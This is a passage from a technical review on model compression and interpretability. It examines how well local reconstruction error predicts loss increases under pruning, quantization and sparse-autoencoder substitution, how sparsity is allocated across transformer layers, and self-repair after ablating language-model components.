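The error (0.1, 0) has a squared size of 0.01 and raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. The error (0, 0.5) has a squared size of 0.25 and raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125. The second error is 25 times larger by the local measure but raises the loss only a quarter as much.

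Local error and loss increase rank all small errors in the same order only if the gradient is zero and the curvature is positive and the same in every direction. If the gradient isn't zero, a small error $e$ along it raises the loss, while the equally large error $-e$ lowers it. If the curvature differs between two directions, errors of equal size in those directions raise the loss by different amounts. Slightly shrinking the error that raises the loss more makes it the smaller of the two, but it still raises the loss more. Across a dataset, the curvature must also be the same for every input, because local error weights all inputs equally.

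When the gradient is zero, a larger error can increase the loss less than a smaller one if it lies in a direction of lower curvature, but only up to a certain ratio of their squared sizes. In the example, the curvatures differ by a factor of 100, so an error with more than 100 times the squared size of another always increases the loss more. If some directions have no curvature, there is no such limit.

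### Where the curvature comes from

A network that chooses between two answers can produce almost the same matrix. Suppose the layer's two channels determine the log-odds of answer A through $z=20y_1+2y_2$, and for some input $z=0$, so the network gives each answer a probability $p$ of one half. The curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)=0.25$. With respect to the channels it is

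$$H=0.25\begin{pmatrix}20\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}20&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}100&10\\10&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two earlier errors shift the log-odds by 2 and 1, and the curvature term again gives loss increases of 0.5 and 0.125. If the two answers are equally likely to be right, the exact average increases are 0.434 and 0.120, so the approximation is about 15% too high for the first error.

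Because of the off-diagonal entries, errors along one direction have no effect. The error (0.05, −0.5) leaves the log-odds unchanged because its two contributions, 20 × 0.05 and 2 × (−0.5), cancel. Its squared size is 0.2525, which is larger than that of either harmful error.

If a layer has many more outputs than the network has classes, then for any single input there are directions in which a small error in those outputs barely changes the predictions. With ten classes, the probabilities can change in at most nine independent ways, because they must sum to 1. A layer with 512 outputs therefore has at least 503 independent directions in which a small error has no first-order effect on the probabilities. These directions can differ between inputs, so the average curvature over a dataset may still be positive in every direction.

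The change in loss also depends on the network's confidence. If the network gave answer A a probability of 0.99, $p(1-p)$ would fall to 0.0099 and the curvature term for the same small error would be about 25 times smaller, though the local reconstruction error would stay the same.

We can also measure how far the predicted probabilities move from the original ones, usually with the KL divergence, instead of measuring the loss. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so its gradient at the original output is zero, and the effect of a small error depends mainly on the curvature. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) treats this curvature as a measure of distance between activations, called the "pullback Fisher–Rao metric". Two activations can be close in ordinary distance and far apart in this metric, or the reverse. The paper uses the metric only as theoretical motivation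 and doesn't compute it for a trained model.

### When the gradient term cancels

For a single input, the gradient term can be larger than the curvature term. In the two-answer network, the gradient is (−10, −1) if A is right and (10, 1) if B is right. The error (0.1, 0) changes the loss by about −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 if A is right and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 if B is right. If both answers are equally likely, the gradient terms cancel and the average increase is 0.5.

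For pruning, there is a more general reason to expect cancellation. Let $x$ be the inputs of a linear layer and $\Delta W$ the change to its weights, including any compensation. The error in the output is $e=\Delta W x$, so the average gradient term is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[g^\top\Delta W\,x]=\big\langle \Delta W,\ \mathbb{E}[g\,x^\top]\big\rangle$$

The matrix $\mathbb{E}[gx^\top]$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights, so it is zero at a minimum of the training loss. The average gradient term is then also zero, whichever components an engineer removes. In practice some of it remains, because training may stop before a minimum or may include a penalty on large weights, and because the calibration data may differ from the training data. The argument applies only to errors that are linear in the layer's inputs.

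The curvature condition has no similar reason to hold. Asiaee works out what it requires when an engineer replaces a unit's activation with a constant $c$. If $a_s$, $g_s$ and $h_s$ are the unit's activation, gradient and curvature for input $s$, the constant that minimizes the estimated loss is

$$c^\star=\frac{\sum_s (h_s a_s-g_s)}{\sum_s h_s}$$

If every gradient is zero and every curvature is the same, $c^\star$ is the average activation. The local error of replacing a unit's activation with this average is the unit's variance, and ranking units by variance also ranks them by estimated damage.

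Unequal curvature changes the best replacement as well as the ranking. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 for one input, where the curvature is 9, and 2 for another, where the curvature is 1, and both gradients are zero. Replacing both activations with their average, 1, gives a mean squared error of 1 and a loss increase of 2.5. The constant that minimizes the loss increase is 0.2, which raises the mean squared error to 1.64 but lowers the loss increase to 0.9. Compensation by ordinary least squares has the same weakness, because it gives equal weight to errors on all inputs, however sensitive the loss is to them.

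Unlike cross-entropy, accuracy changes only when an error moves an input across a decision boundary. Asiaee uses the margin, the gap between the highest final score and the next highest, to bound how often this can happen. If the margin is always at least $\gamma$ and the expected squared change in the scores is $D$, the predicted class changes for at most a fraction $4D/\gamma^2$ of inputs. With $\gamma=2$ and $D=0.01$, the bound is 1%. Inputs near a boundary have small margins, so a tiny change in the scores can alter the prediction.

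### The linearity theorem

A theorem about quantization seems at first to supply the missing link between local error and loss. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds all the weights a little and deletes none. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, measure the relative squared error in the weights of layer $l$:

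$$t_l^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat W_l-W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_F^2}$$

Here $W_l$ and $\hat W_l$ are the weights before and after rounding. For small errors, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{perplexity after}]\ \approx\ \text{perplexity before}+\sum_l\alpha_l\,t_l^2$$

The constant $\alpha_l$ belongs to the layer and doesn't depend on the compression method. The theorem makes three assumptions:

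- The original weights are at a local minimum of perplexity.
- Perplexity is a smooth function of the weights near that point, with three continuous derivatives.
- After rescaling each layer by the size of its weights, the curvature is approximately the same in every direction within a layer, and there are no cross terms between layers.

The proof applies the earlier expansion to the weights. The first assumption removes the gradient term. This assumption is unnecessary if the rounding errors average to zero, because the gradient term then averages to zero too. The third assumption reduces the curvature term to one number per layer, $z_l$, and $\alpha_l$ is half of $z_l$.

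Malinovskii and colleagues tested the formula on the language model Llama 3.1 8B at precisions from 2 to 8 bits per weight. Above about 3 bits, the predicted perplexity was close to the measured perplexity. Below that, the predictions diverged from the measurements because the errors were too large for the approximation.

This fit is weaker evidence for uniform curvature than it seems, because the errors involved tend to have no preferred direction. The expected effect of a random error of this kind depends only on its size and the average curvature. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, a random error with an expected squared size of 0.01 raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × 50.5, or about 0.25, on average, just as it would if the curvature were 50.5 in both directions. Malinovskii and colleagues estimate each $\alpha_l$ by adding Gaussian noise to the layer at 15 different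 strengths and measuring perplexity. Their quantizer also randomly rotates the weights before rounding, which makes the rounding errors behave more like noise. Pruning errors may have a preferred direction, because the weights to remove are chosen deliberately.

If the formula did apply to pruning, deleting the smallest weights in a layer would be best, because it minimizes $t_l^2$. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, deleting the smallest half of LLaMA-7B's weights did much worse than choosing weights by Wanda's activation-based score. The errors were probably too large for the theorem to apply, so this result doesn't refute it. If the weights follow a normal distribution, deleting the smaller half gives a relative squared error of about 7%, roughly twice that of the best 3-bit rounding of individual weights.

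### Weight error and output error

Malinovskii and colleagues say that their theorem relates "reconstruction error" to perplexity, but they mean error in the weights. They state that it has "no direct bearing" on methods that minimize the error in a layer's output, such as GPTQ, a quantization method closely related to SparseGPT. The two errors are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^\top),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

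Weight error and output error are proportional for every change only if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which requires all inputs to have the same energy and no cross terms. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs with zero mean have energies of 100 and 1. Changing either weight by 0.1 causes the same weight error, but the output error is 1 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second.

If the loss had the same curvature in every direction of the layer's output, the first change would increase the loss 100 times as much as the second. If it had the same curvature in every direction of the weights, the two changes would increase the loss equally. Both conditions can be true only if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, so the theorem's third assumption usually conflicts with the assumption of equal output curvature that would justify local reconstruction error.

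Malinovskii and colleagues' method, which minimizes weight error and gives more bits to sensitive layers, did better than GPTQ on Llama 3.1 8B at 3.25 bits per weight, with a perplexity of 6.39 compared with 7.13. The original model's perplexity was 5.61. The methods also differ in their rounding grids and in how they divide bits between layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of error measure. Malinovskii and colleagues' method can also be combined with GPTQ. Using its grids within GPTQ lowered GPTQ's perplexity from 5.78 to 5.56 on Llama-2-7B at about 3 bits.

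*BARQ* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents short blocks of weights by entries in a shared codebook, and multiplies each squared weight error by a curvature estimate from calibration data. The paper gives two conditions under which this weighted error is proportional to the expected output error of one layer: $\Sigma$ is diagonal, and the curvature estimates are proportional to its diagonal entries. The first condition rules out overlap between inputs, as ModHiFi's ranking theorem does for contributions, and it fails for most pairs of ReLU activations.

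Cui and colleagues also show when lowering the weighted error for the whole model must lower the loss. Let $\eta$ be the gap between the actual loss change and half the weighted error. If refining the codebook lowers the weighted error by $m$, the loss is certain to fall when

$$m>2(\eta_{\text{before}}+\eta_{\text{after}})$$

For example, if both gaps are 0.01, the weighted error has to fall by more than 0.04. The guarantee is most useful for large improvements to a model that is still close to the original, where the quadratic approximation is accurate.

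### Replacing activations with imperfect reconstructions

Interpretability research on sparse autoencoders provides a more direct test of whether errors of the same size change the loss by the same amount. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that approximates a layer's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually train it to minimize the squared error of this approximation, hoping that each direction represents a recognizable concept.

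Replacing the original vector with the sum introduces an error whose size is easy to measure. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result by Gao and colleagues that such errors can degrade a model to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computation. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), the replacement left a language model's top prediction unchanged for only 0.8% of tokens at layer 4, compared with 67% at layer 30.

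In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running total that each transformer block reads and adds to. The replacement was either a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction or a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. Across two million tokens, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer, and raised the loss two to four times as much. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

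One possible explanation was that reconstruction errors at many positions in a text reinforced each other, while random errors cancelled. Gurnee therefore replaced the activation of a single token and still found a ratio above 2 for that token's prediction. Gurnee also compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each. Many reconstructions were no worse than a typical random vector, but many others were far worse.

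Gurnee and several commenters suggested that the comparison might be unfair because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The second-order expansion shows why this would matter. If GPT-2 small's later layers responded equally to a quarter of the 768 directions in its activation space and ignored the rest, an error confined to that quarter would increase the loss four times as much as a random error of the same size.

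In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation with better random errors. Each error was the difference between two activations from other texts, or between two artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones, rescaled to the chosen length. An earlier baseline had moved each activation towards another one, which does extra damage because it partly subtracts the original activation.

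With the new baselines, random errors were generally about as harmful as the autoencoder's errors. At layer 6, the two were nearly equal for several autoencoders, but the result varied considerably between layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarizes this work as showing that the effect disappears, which is too strong given that variation. Still, most of the original gap seems to have come from comparing errors in typical directions of activation with errors in arbitrary directions.

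Pruning a layer produces an error that combines contributions the network actually makes, so the error is probably closer to the new baselines than to uniform noise. If so, a test that adds uniform noise to a layer would underestimate the damage from pruning.

Engels and colleagues provide some evidence that, among errors of a similar kind, size is a reasonable guide to the change in loss. They split each autoencoder's error into a part that a linear function of the original activation can predict and a remainder. Each part raised the cross-entropy roughly in proportion to its size, although the two parts differed in other ways. For example, new autoencoders trained on the remainder had higher reconstruction errors and found less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part.

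### Larger errors with less damage

Local error is a much worse guide to the change in loss when a method is trained to keep its errors in directions that have little effect on the loss. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders to reproduce GPT-2 small's final predictions instead of one layer's activations. With the same number of active dictionary directions, these "end-to-end" autoencoders increased the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary ones, which are trained on one layer's activations. More training data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably improve the ordinary autoencoders.

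The end-to-end autoencoders reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the ordinary ones, both at the layer where they were inserted and at every later layer. The network may therefore have reached similar predictions by a different computation. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues also trained a version that had to match the activations of the later layers. Its errors in those layers were almost the same as the ordinary autoencoder's. It was still less accurate at the layer where it was inserted, but it raised the loss by less (0.125 compared with 0.145) and used fewer active directions per token (about 37 compared with 69).

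When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened end-to-end errors without changing their directions, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The curvature at the original activation therefore describes only a limited region around it.

A small adjustment to an autoencoder can remove much of the excess loss. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained autoencoders in the ordinary way, then briefly fine-tuned them on a mixture of KL divergence and reconstruction error. The fine-tuning used 25 million tokens, 0.5–10% of a typical training run, and reduced the loss increase by 20–50%. A rank-2 adjustment, which can change a weight matrix in only two independent directions, achieved more than half of the improvement. Karvonen concludes that ordinary training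 leaves a common source of error that is easy to correct. The result is also consistent with the idea that a few sensitive directions account for much of the loss increase.

Later work found similar reversals without training on the final output. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) first predict each selected layer's activation from an earlier one with a linear map plus a constant, then train the autoencoder only on what the map misses. On the language model Pythia-1.4B, this method recovered 78–86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 82–90% for ordinary autoencoders. Yet when they replaced the activations at four layers with reconstructions of the original activations, the new method gave a lower loss at every sparsity level tested.

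The advantage was less consistent when each autoencoder received activations that earlier replacements had already altered. The ordinary autoencoders did better with very few directions per token, while the new ones did better with 160 or 320. The experiment also changes several layers at once, so part of the gain may come from how the errors interact.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) compares five types of autoencoder with 64 active directions per token. The table gives the KL divergence in the paper's own units:

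| Autoencoder | Relative reconstruction error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 651 |
| Gated | 0.36 | 659 |

Reconstructions with larger local error generally change the predictions more here, although RouteSAE changes them less than TopK despite its larger error. Substituting ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered the cross-entropy below that of the original model. The paper attributes this to discarding parts of the activation that don't help prediction and shifting probability towards the correct next token. In the expansion, the gradient term was negative and outweighed the increase in loss from the curvature term. The KL divergence still rose because the predictions, though better, moved away from the original model's.

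### Weighting the local error

A natural correction is to replace the squared error $e^\top e$ with a weighted version, $e^\top M e$, in which $M$ gives more weight to sensitive directions. One option is the average product of the gradient with itself:

$$M=\mathbb{E}\,[g\,g^\top],\qquad e^\top M e=\mathbb{E}\,[(g^\top e)^2]$$

An error then counts more the more strongly it aligns with the gradients, regardless of sign. In *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, Jokar (2026) traces this kind of weighting to Young and colleagues, who in 2022 used the covariance of the gradients of the network's final output to compress image networks.

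Computing these gradients doesn't necessarily require labels. An engineer can draw each label at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. In the two-answer network, this gives the gradients (−10, −1) and (10, 1) with equal probability, and the average of $gg^\top$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix}100&10\\10&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This is exactly the curvature matrix described earlier. For any network that predicts probabilities, the same procedure gives the curvature of the KL divergence.

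Simplifying $M$ loses some of the benefit. Averaging it over inputs ignores that the same error can be harmful for one input and harmless for another. Keeping only the diagonal, as Cui and colleagues do with their curvature weights, ignores interactions between channels. For example, diagonal weights of 100 and 1 would predict a loss increase of 0.25 for the harmless error (0.05, −0.5).

Gradients can also guide the choice of components without changing the training objective. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients as well as activations to select an autoencoder's active directions for each input. Ordinary autoencoders tend to neglect features that have small activations but strongly influence the output. The gradient-based version preserved the model's performance better with the same number of active directions.

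All these methods need more of the network than a plain local score does:

| Measure | Labels needed? | What it requires beyond the layer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Local reconstruction error | No | Forward passes through the earlier layers |
| Layer constants estimated with noise | No, if it uses KL divergence | Many forward passes through the whole network |
| Error weighted by gradients | No, if the labels come from the model's predictions | Forward and backward passes through the later layers |
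| KL divergence from the original predictions | No | Forward passes through the whole network, and backward passes for training |
| Task loss, or its gradient | Yes | Forward passes through the whole network, and backward passes for the gradient |

Braun and colleagues' end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Karvonen estimates that producing the activations can take up to 48 times as much computation when researchers train six autoencoders on a middle layer. Training on KL divergence quadruples the computation for each pass, running the model to its final layer doubles it again, and the six autoencoders can no longer share one set of stored activations. Karvonen's short fine-tuning stage avoids most of this extra computation.

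Most of the methods in the table, including those that account for curvature, therefore need only a model's weights and some unlabelled inputs. The lack of labels is a reason to avoid the task loss, but not to prefer plain local error to a gradient-weighted version.

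## Comparing scores between layers

Pruning a whole network requires deciding how much to remove from each layer, as well as which components to remove within it. A local score can rank the components within every layer correctly and still be misleading when compared between layers. An error of a given size may be large relative to one layer's activations and negligible relative to another's, and later layers may amplify errors from some layers and shrink errors from others.

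### The growth of activations with depth

The value of a transformer's residual stream after a given layer is that layer's hidden state. In trained transformers, hidden states grow substantially with depth, as Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, point out. Suppose the hidden state has a length of 10 after layer 3 and 100 after layer 30. An error of length 1 gives a local reconstruction error of 1 in both places, but it is 10% of the hidden state at layer 3 and only 1% at layer 30. Jing's group therefore measures relative error:

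$$\mathcal R_\ell=\frac{\|\tilde h_\ell-h_\ell\|_F}{\|h_\ell\|_F}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the original hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $\tilde h_\ell$ is the altered one.

Subset fidelity is relative to the energy of a layer's own output, but in a transformer that output is only one addition to the residual stream. Suppose an early block adds an output with energy 100 to a stream with energy 1,000, and a late block adds an output with energy 10 to a stream with energy 10,000. If pruning leaves both with a fidelity of 0.9, the missing energy is 1% of the stream's energy for the early block and 0.01% for the late block.

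### Noise injected into Llama-2-7B

Jing and colleagues tested how later layers change an error by adding random Gaussian noise to the hidden state after one layer of Llama-2-7B, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and recording the relative error after every later layer. They scaled the noise to a fixed fraction of the hidden state's size. The fractions included 0.01, chosen to match the errors that pruning a layer produces, and 0.0001.

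At 0.01, the result depended on where the noise was added. Later layers generally amplified errors from early layers. When the errors came from middle or late layers, the relative error fell steadily with depth, and the angle between the altered and original hidden states shrank. Depth alone did not determine the outcome, since middle layers only a few positions apart could differ substantially.

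The drift ratio summarizes the result for each layer:

$$r_\ell=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{\mathcal R_L}{\mathcal R_\ell}\right]$$

where $L$ is the last layer. If an error starts at 1% of the hidden state and ends at 0.4%, the drift ratio is 0.4. A ratio below 1 means absorption and a ratio above 1 means amplification. Other language models showed the same overall pattern across layers, with different strengths.

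At a noise level of 0.0001, the network no longer absorbed the noise, which grew with depth whether it was injected at layer 1, 12 or 24. Jing and colleagues suggest that the network responds almost linearly to tiny errors, so the small amplifications at each layer multiply together. Larger errors, they suggest, engage the nonlinear parts (normalization, attention and the activation functions), which pull the hidden state back towards its usual path.

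This explanation is plausible, but two simpler effects could produce part of the same pattern. The first is that the hidden state grows. If an error of length 1 sits in a hidden state of length 100, and later blocks lengthen the hidden state to 250 without changing the error, the relative error falls from 1% to 0.4%. The drift ratio is then 0.4 even though no layer has corrected the error. Growth also shrinks the angle, so a smaller angle is only weak evidence that the layers rotate the hidden state back. However, growth cannot explain the reversal at small noise, because the original hidden states are the same in both tests.

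Rounding might explain the result at the smaller noise level. Jing and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic, which can round a number by up to about 0.0005 of its value, five times the relative size of that noise. Once the noise changes a few numbers, later layers round differently and add new errors. Jing's group argues that the smooth transition between the two regimes rules out numerical artifacts, but rounding could also produce a smooth transition, because its errors would gradually matter less as the injected noise grew. Repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic would settle whether rounding is responsible. The amplification of early errors at 0.01 is better supported, since neither effect accounts for it.

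The drift ratio also stops at the last hidden state, so it doesn't measure the loss.

### The argument that early errors raise all later ones

An earlier analysis reached a simpler conclusion. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective*, argue that errors build up from layer to layer in an "explosion", so that an engineer should prune early layers least. They treat a layer as a matrix $W$ acting on inputs $X$, with pruned weights $\tilde W$ and altered inputs $\tilde X$. As in the bound of Dong and colleagues, the layer's error has two sources, its own pruning and the errors it inherits:

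$$WX-\tilde W\tilde X=(W-\tilde W)X+\tilde W(X-\tilde X)$$

Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. Huang and colleagues drop the cross term, arguing that it is small for large matrices, and conclude that

$$\|WX-\tilde W\tilde X\|_F^2>\sigma_{\min}^2(\tilde W)\,\|X-\tilde X\|_F^2$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero singular value of the pruned matrix. A larger error in one layer therefore raises the floor under the next layer's error, and so on to the end of the network.

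Neither step holds in general. For example, a layer with a single weight of 2 and an input of 1 has an output of 2. If pruning earlier layers raises the input to 2 and compression lowers the weight to 1, the output is still 2, so the error is zero, although the inequality implies that it is above 1. The channel pruning method of He and colleagues is designed to produce this kind of cancellation.

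The inequality also requires a matrix that maps no nonzero error to zero. This rules out any matrix with more inputs than outputs, such as the second one in each feed-forward block of Llama-2-7B, which has 11,008 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Even where there is a lower bound, it may be so far below the actual error that raising the bound doesn't affect the error.

Jing and colleagues accept that total error grows with depth when someone prunes the whole model. They reconcile this with absorption by distinguishing the total from the error each layer adds, which shrinks as it passes through later layers. For example, if every layer adds an error of 1, all in the same direction, and passes on only 90% of the error it receives, the total is 1 after the first layer, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third, and it keeps rising toward 10.

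The reconciliation explains why the total error grows, but it removes the reason for protecting early layers. In this example, only about 4% of the first layer's error survives to layer 32, while all of the last layer's error does, so the early layers would be the safest to prune. The case for protecting them has to rest on the measurement that later layers amplify early errors. Both approaches protect the early layers, but they can disagree about the rest. Huang's group prunes the last layers most heavily. The last layer's drift ratio is exactly 1 by definition, so if most layers absorb errors, pruning by drift ratio would move some of the pruning from the end of the network to the middle.

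### Dividing the pruning between layers

The method of Huang and colleagues, called ATP, raises the sparsity (the share of weights removed) by the same amount from each layer to the next:

$$s_i=S-\frac{\beta(L-1)}{2}+\beta(i-1)$$

$S$ is the average sparsity and $\beta$ is the step. With 32 layers, an average of 70% and a step of 0.01, the first layer loses 54.5% of its weights and the last loses 85.5%. Only $\beta$ needs to be chosen, and it is chosen by trying about nine values and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

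They compare ATP with two methods that score each layer separately. OWL prunes a layer less if it has many unusually large activations, and AlphaPruning uses the distribution of the singular values of each layer's weights. These are the perplexities of Llama-2-7B on WikiText-2 after pruning with Wanda:

| Weights removed | Same share in every layer | OWL | AlphaPruning | ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
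| 50% | 6.92 | 6.87 | 6.88 | 6.82 |
| 60% | 10.96 | 9.80 | 9.78 | 9.15 |
| 70% | 74.26 | 30.38 | 28.87 | 22.16 |
| 80% | 1,980.85 | 629.99 | 1,672.49 | 425.12 |

How sparsity is divided between layers makes little difference at 50% sparsity and a large difference at 70%, where the model is already badly damaged. At 70%, ATP raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 35.33% to 45.83%, but the intact model scored 61.88%. A search over separate sparsities for all 32 layers took 33 hours and did no better than ATP, which took 18 minutes (22.10 against 22.16 at 70%). These results are good evidence that late layers tolerate more pruning in such models, but they aren't evidence for the theorem, because the search for $\beta$ would find a useful slope whatever caused it.

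Jing and colleagues use the drift ratio to correct an existing allocation of sparsity across layers. They take the logarithm of each layer's ratio, clip it to between $-\log 3$ and $\log 3$, and subtract the average across layers. Layers above the average lose some sparsity and layers below it gain some, while the total stays the same. For example, if three layers have ratios of 2, 1 and 0.5 and an original allocation of 60%, 70% and 80%, a correction with a fifth of the allocation's spread gives 58%, 70% and 82%.

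At 70% sparsity, this correction lowered perplexity by an average of 7.13% and raised zero-shot accuracy by a relative average of 1.02%, or about 0.4 percentage points, over seven models, two pruning methods (Wanda and SparseGPT) and two original allocations (OWL and AlphaPruning). Perplexity fell in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the three exceptions all involved Llama-2-13B. The median perplexity reduction was about 4%, lower than the average because of a few large improvements. The largest drop in accuracy, from 47.44% to 39.24% for Llama-2-13B, may be a copying error, since the same 39.24% appears for another model in the same row and the perplexity hardly changed.

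A control experiment shows that the ratio is informative. With Wanda and OWL on Llama-2-7B, the correction lowered perplexity from 30.55 to 23.19, while random corrections of similar strength raised it to 36.72 on average. But ATP, which doesn't measure how any layer responds to errors, reached 22.00 on its own in the same comparison. With Wanda, it beat both corrected allocations in three of the seven models. Like Huang's group, Jing and colleagues tuned the strength of their correction on WikiText-2 perplexity, which is also their main measure of success.

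Other methods stay closer to local reconstruction error. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LSA*, score a layer by its minimal linear reconstruction error after removing the half of its weights that seem least important. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and a fixed choice $M$ of which weights to keep, the smallest error that any adjustment of the kept weights can reach is

$$\min_V\ \|WX-(M\odot V)X\|_F^2$$

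where $M\odot V$ is a matrix that is zero wherever a weight has gone. This is the error left after the best compensation, here for half a layer at once. Layers with a large remaining error count as important and keep more weights. Yang and colleagues report better perplexity and task accuracy than earlier allocation methods at 70% sparsity. Jing and colleagues object that errors of this kind depend on the scale of the hidden states. Removing half the weights also tests each layer at only one point, and a layer that copes well with losing half may not cope with losing 80%.

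In *Relative Repairability*, Zhan, He and colleagues (2026) measure what share of the local damage remains after a repair that takes little compute. They prune one layer of an image classifier, measure the relative error in its activations, rescale each channel to restore its original variance, update the BatchNorm statistics, and measure the error again. The score is the error after the repair divided by the error before it. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the damage, so a layer whose error falls from 10 to 2 (a score of 0.2) looks safer to prune than one whose error falls from 0.1 to 0.05 (a score of 0.5).

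The repair ratio did better than raw local error in much of the tested range. With 92.5% of its weights removed, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 classified 66.26% of images correctly with the repair ratio, 60.22% with raw local error and 63.88% with ERK, a rule that uses only the shapes of the layers. The ratio beat ERK only near the point where accuracy collapses. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, ERK was slightly better with 90% of weights removed, and the ratio was better at 95% (11.86% accuracy against 9.38%). At 97.5%, accuracy was close to chance with every method.

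### Self-repair

Interpretability researchers found a related problem when they ablated parts of language models to see what those parts did. Later components changed their outputs and made up for much of what was removed. This is called self-repair, and it makes a component's measured ablation effect smaller than its contribution in the intact model.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a token's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities), with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and let the later layers respond. In Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a component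 can also disrupt whatever depends on it.

One study ran 1,209 factual prompts through Chinchilla 7B, such as one asking which sport a named player played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When an attention layer was ablated this way, a later attention layer often raised the same answer's logit more than it had before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, caused models to compensate in this way, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

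Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit of the correct token falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect, so that the prediction improved after the ablation.

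Part of the repair needs no other component to respond. Ablating a head usually shortens the final hidden state, and the last normalization layer then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything the other components wrote. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the change in the logit from this source is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

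If the logit is 20, the lost direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks enough to make $S/S'=1.02$, the logit changes by 0.4 − 0.51 = −0.11, so a 2% rescaling offsets almost four fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Some of the other compensation came from small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and have less to cancel once that output is removed.

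Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism is the general one, and that nothing switches on after an ablation. They tested four language models on judging statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. They varied the signal from those neurons by a factor $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured how much each later component $r$ supported the right answer. The results were close to a straight line:

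$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A component with $\text{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-3$ contributes −2 in the intact model, so it works against the right answer. When the signal is removed, it contributes 1. Its response to the signal is the same as before, even though it looks like a backup taking over. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the responses at values between them fairly well. The share of negative slopes may not hold for components in general, because Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, since the tasks, components and measures all differ.

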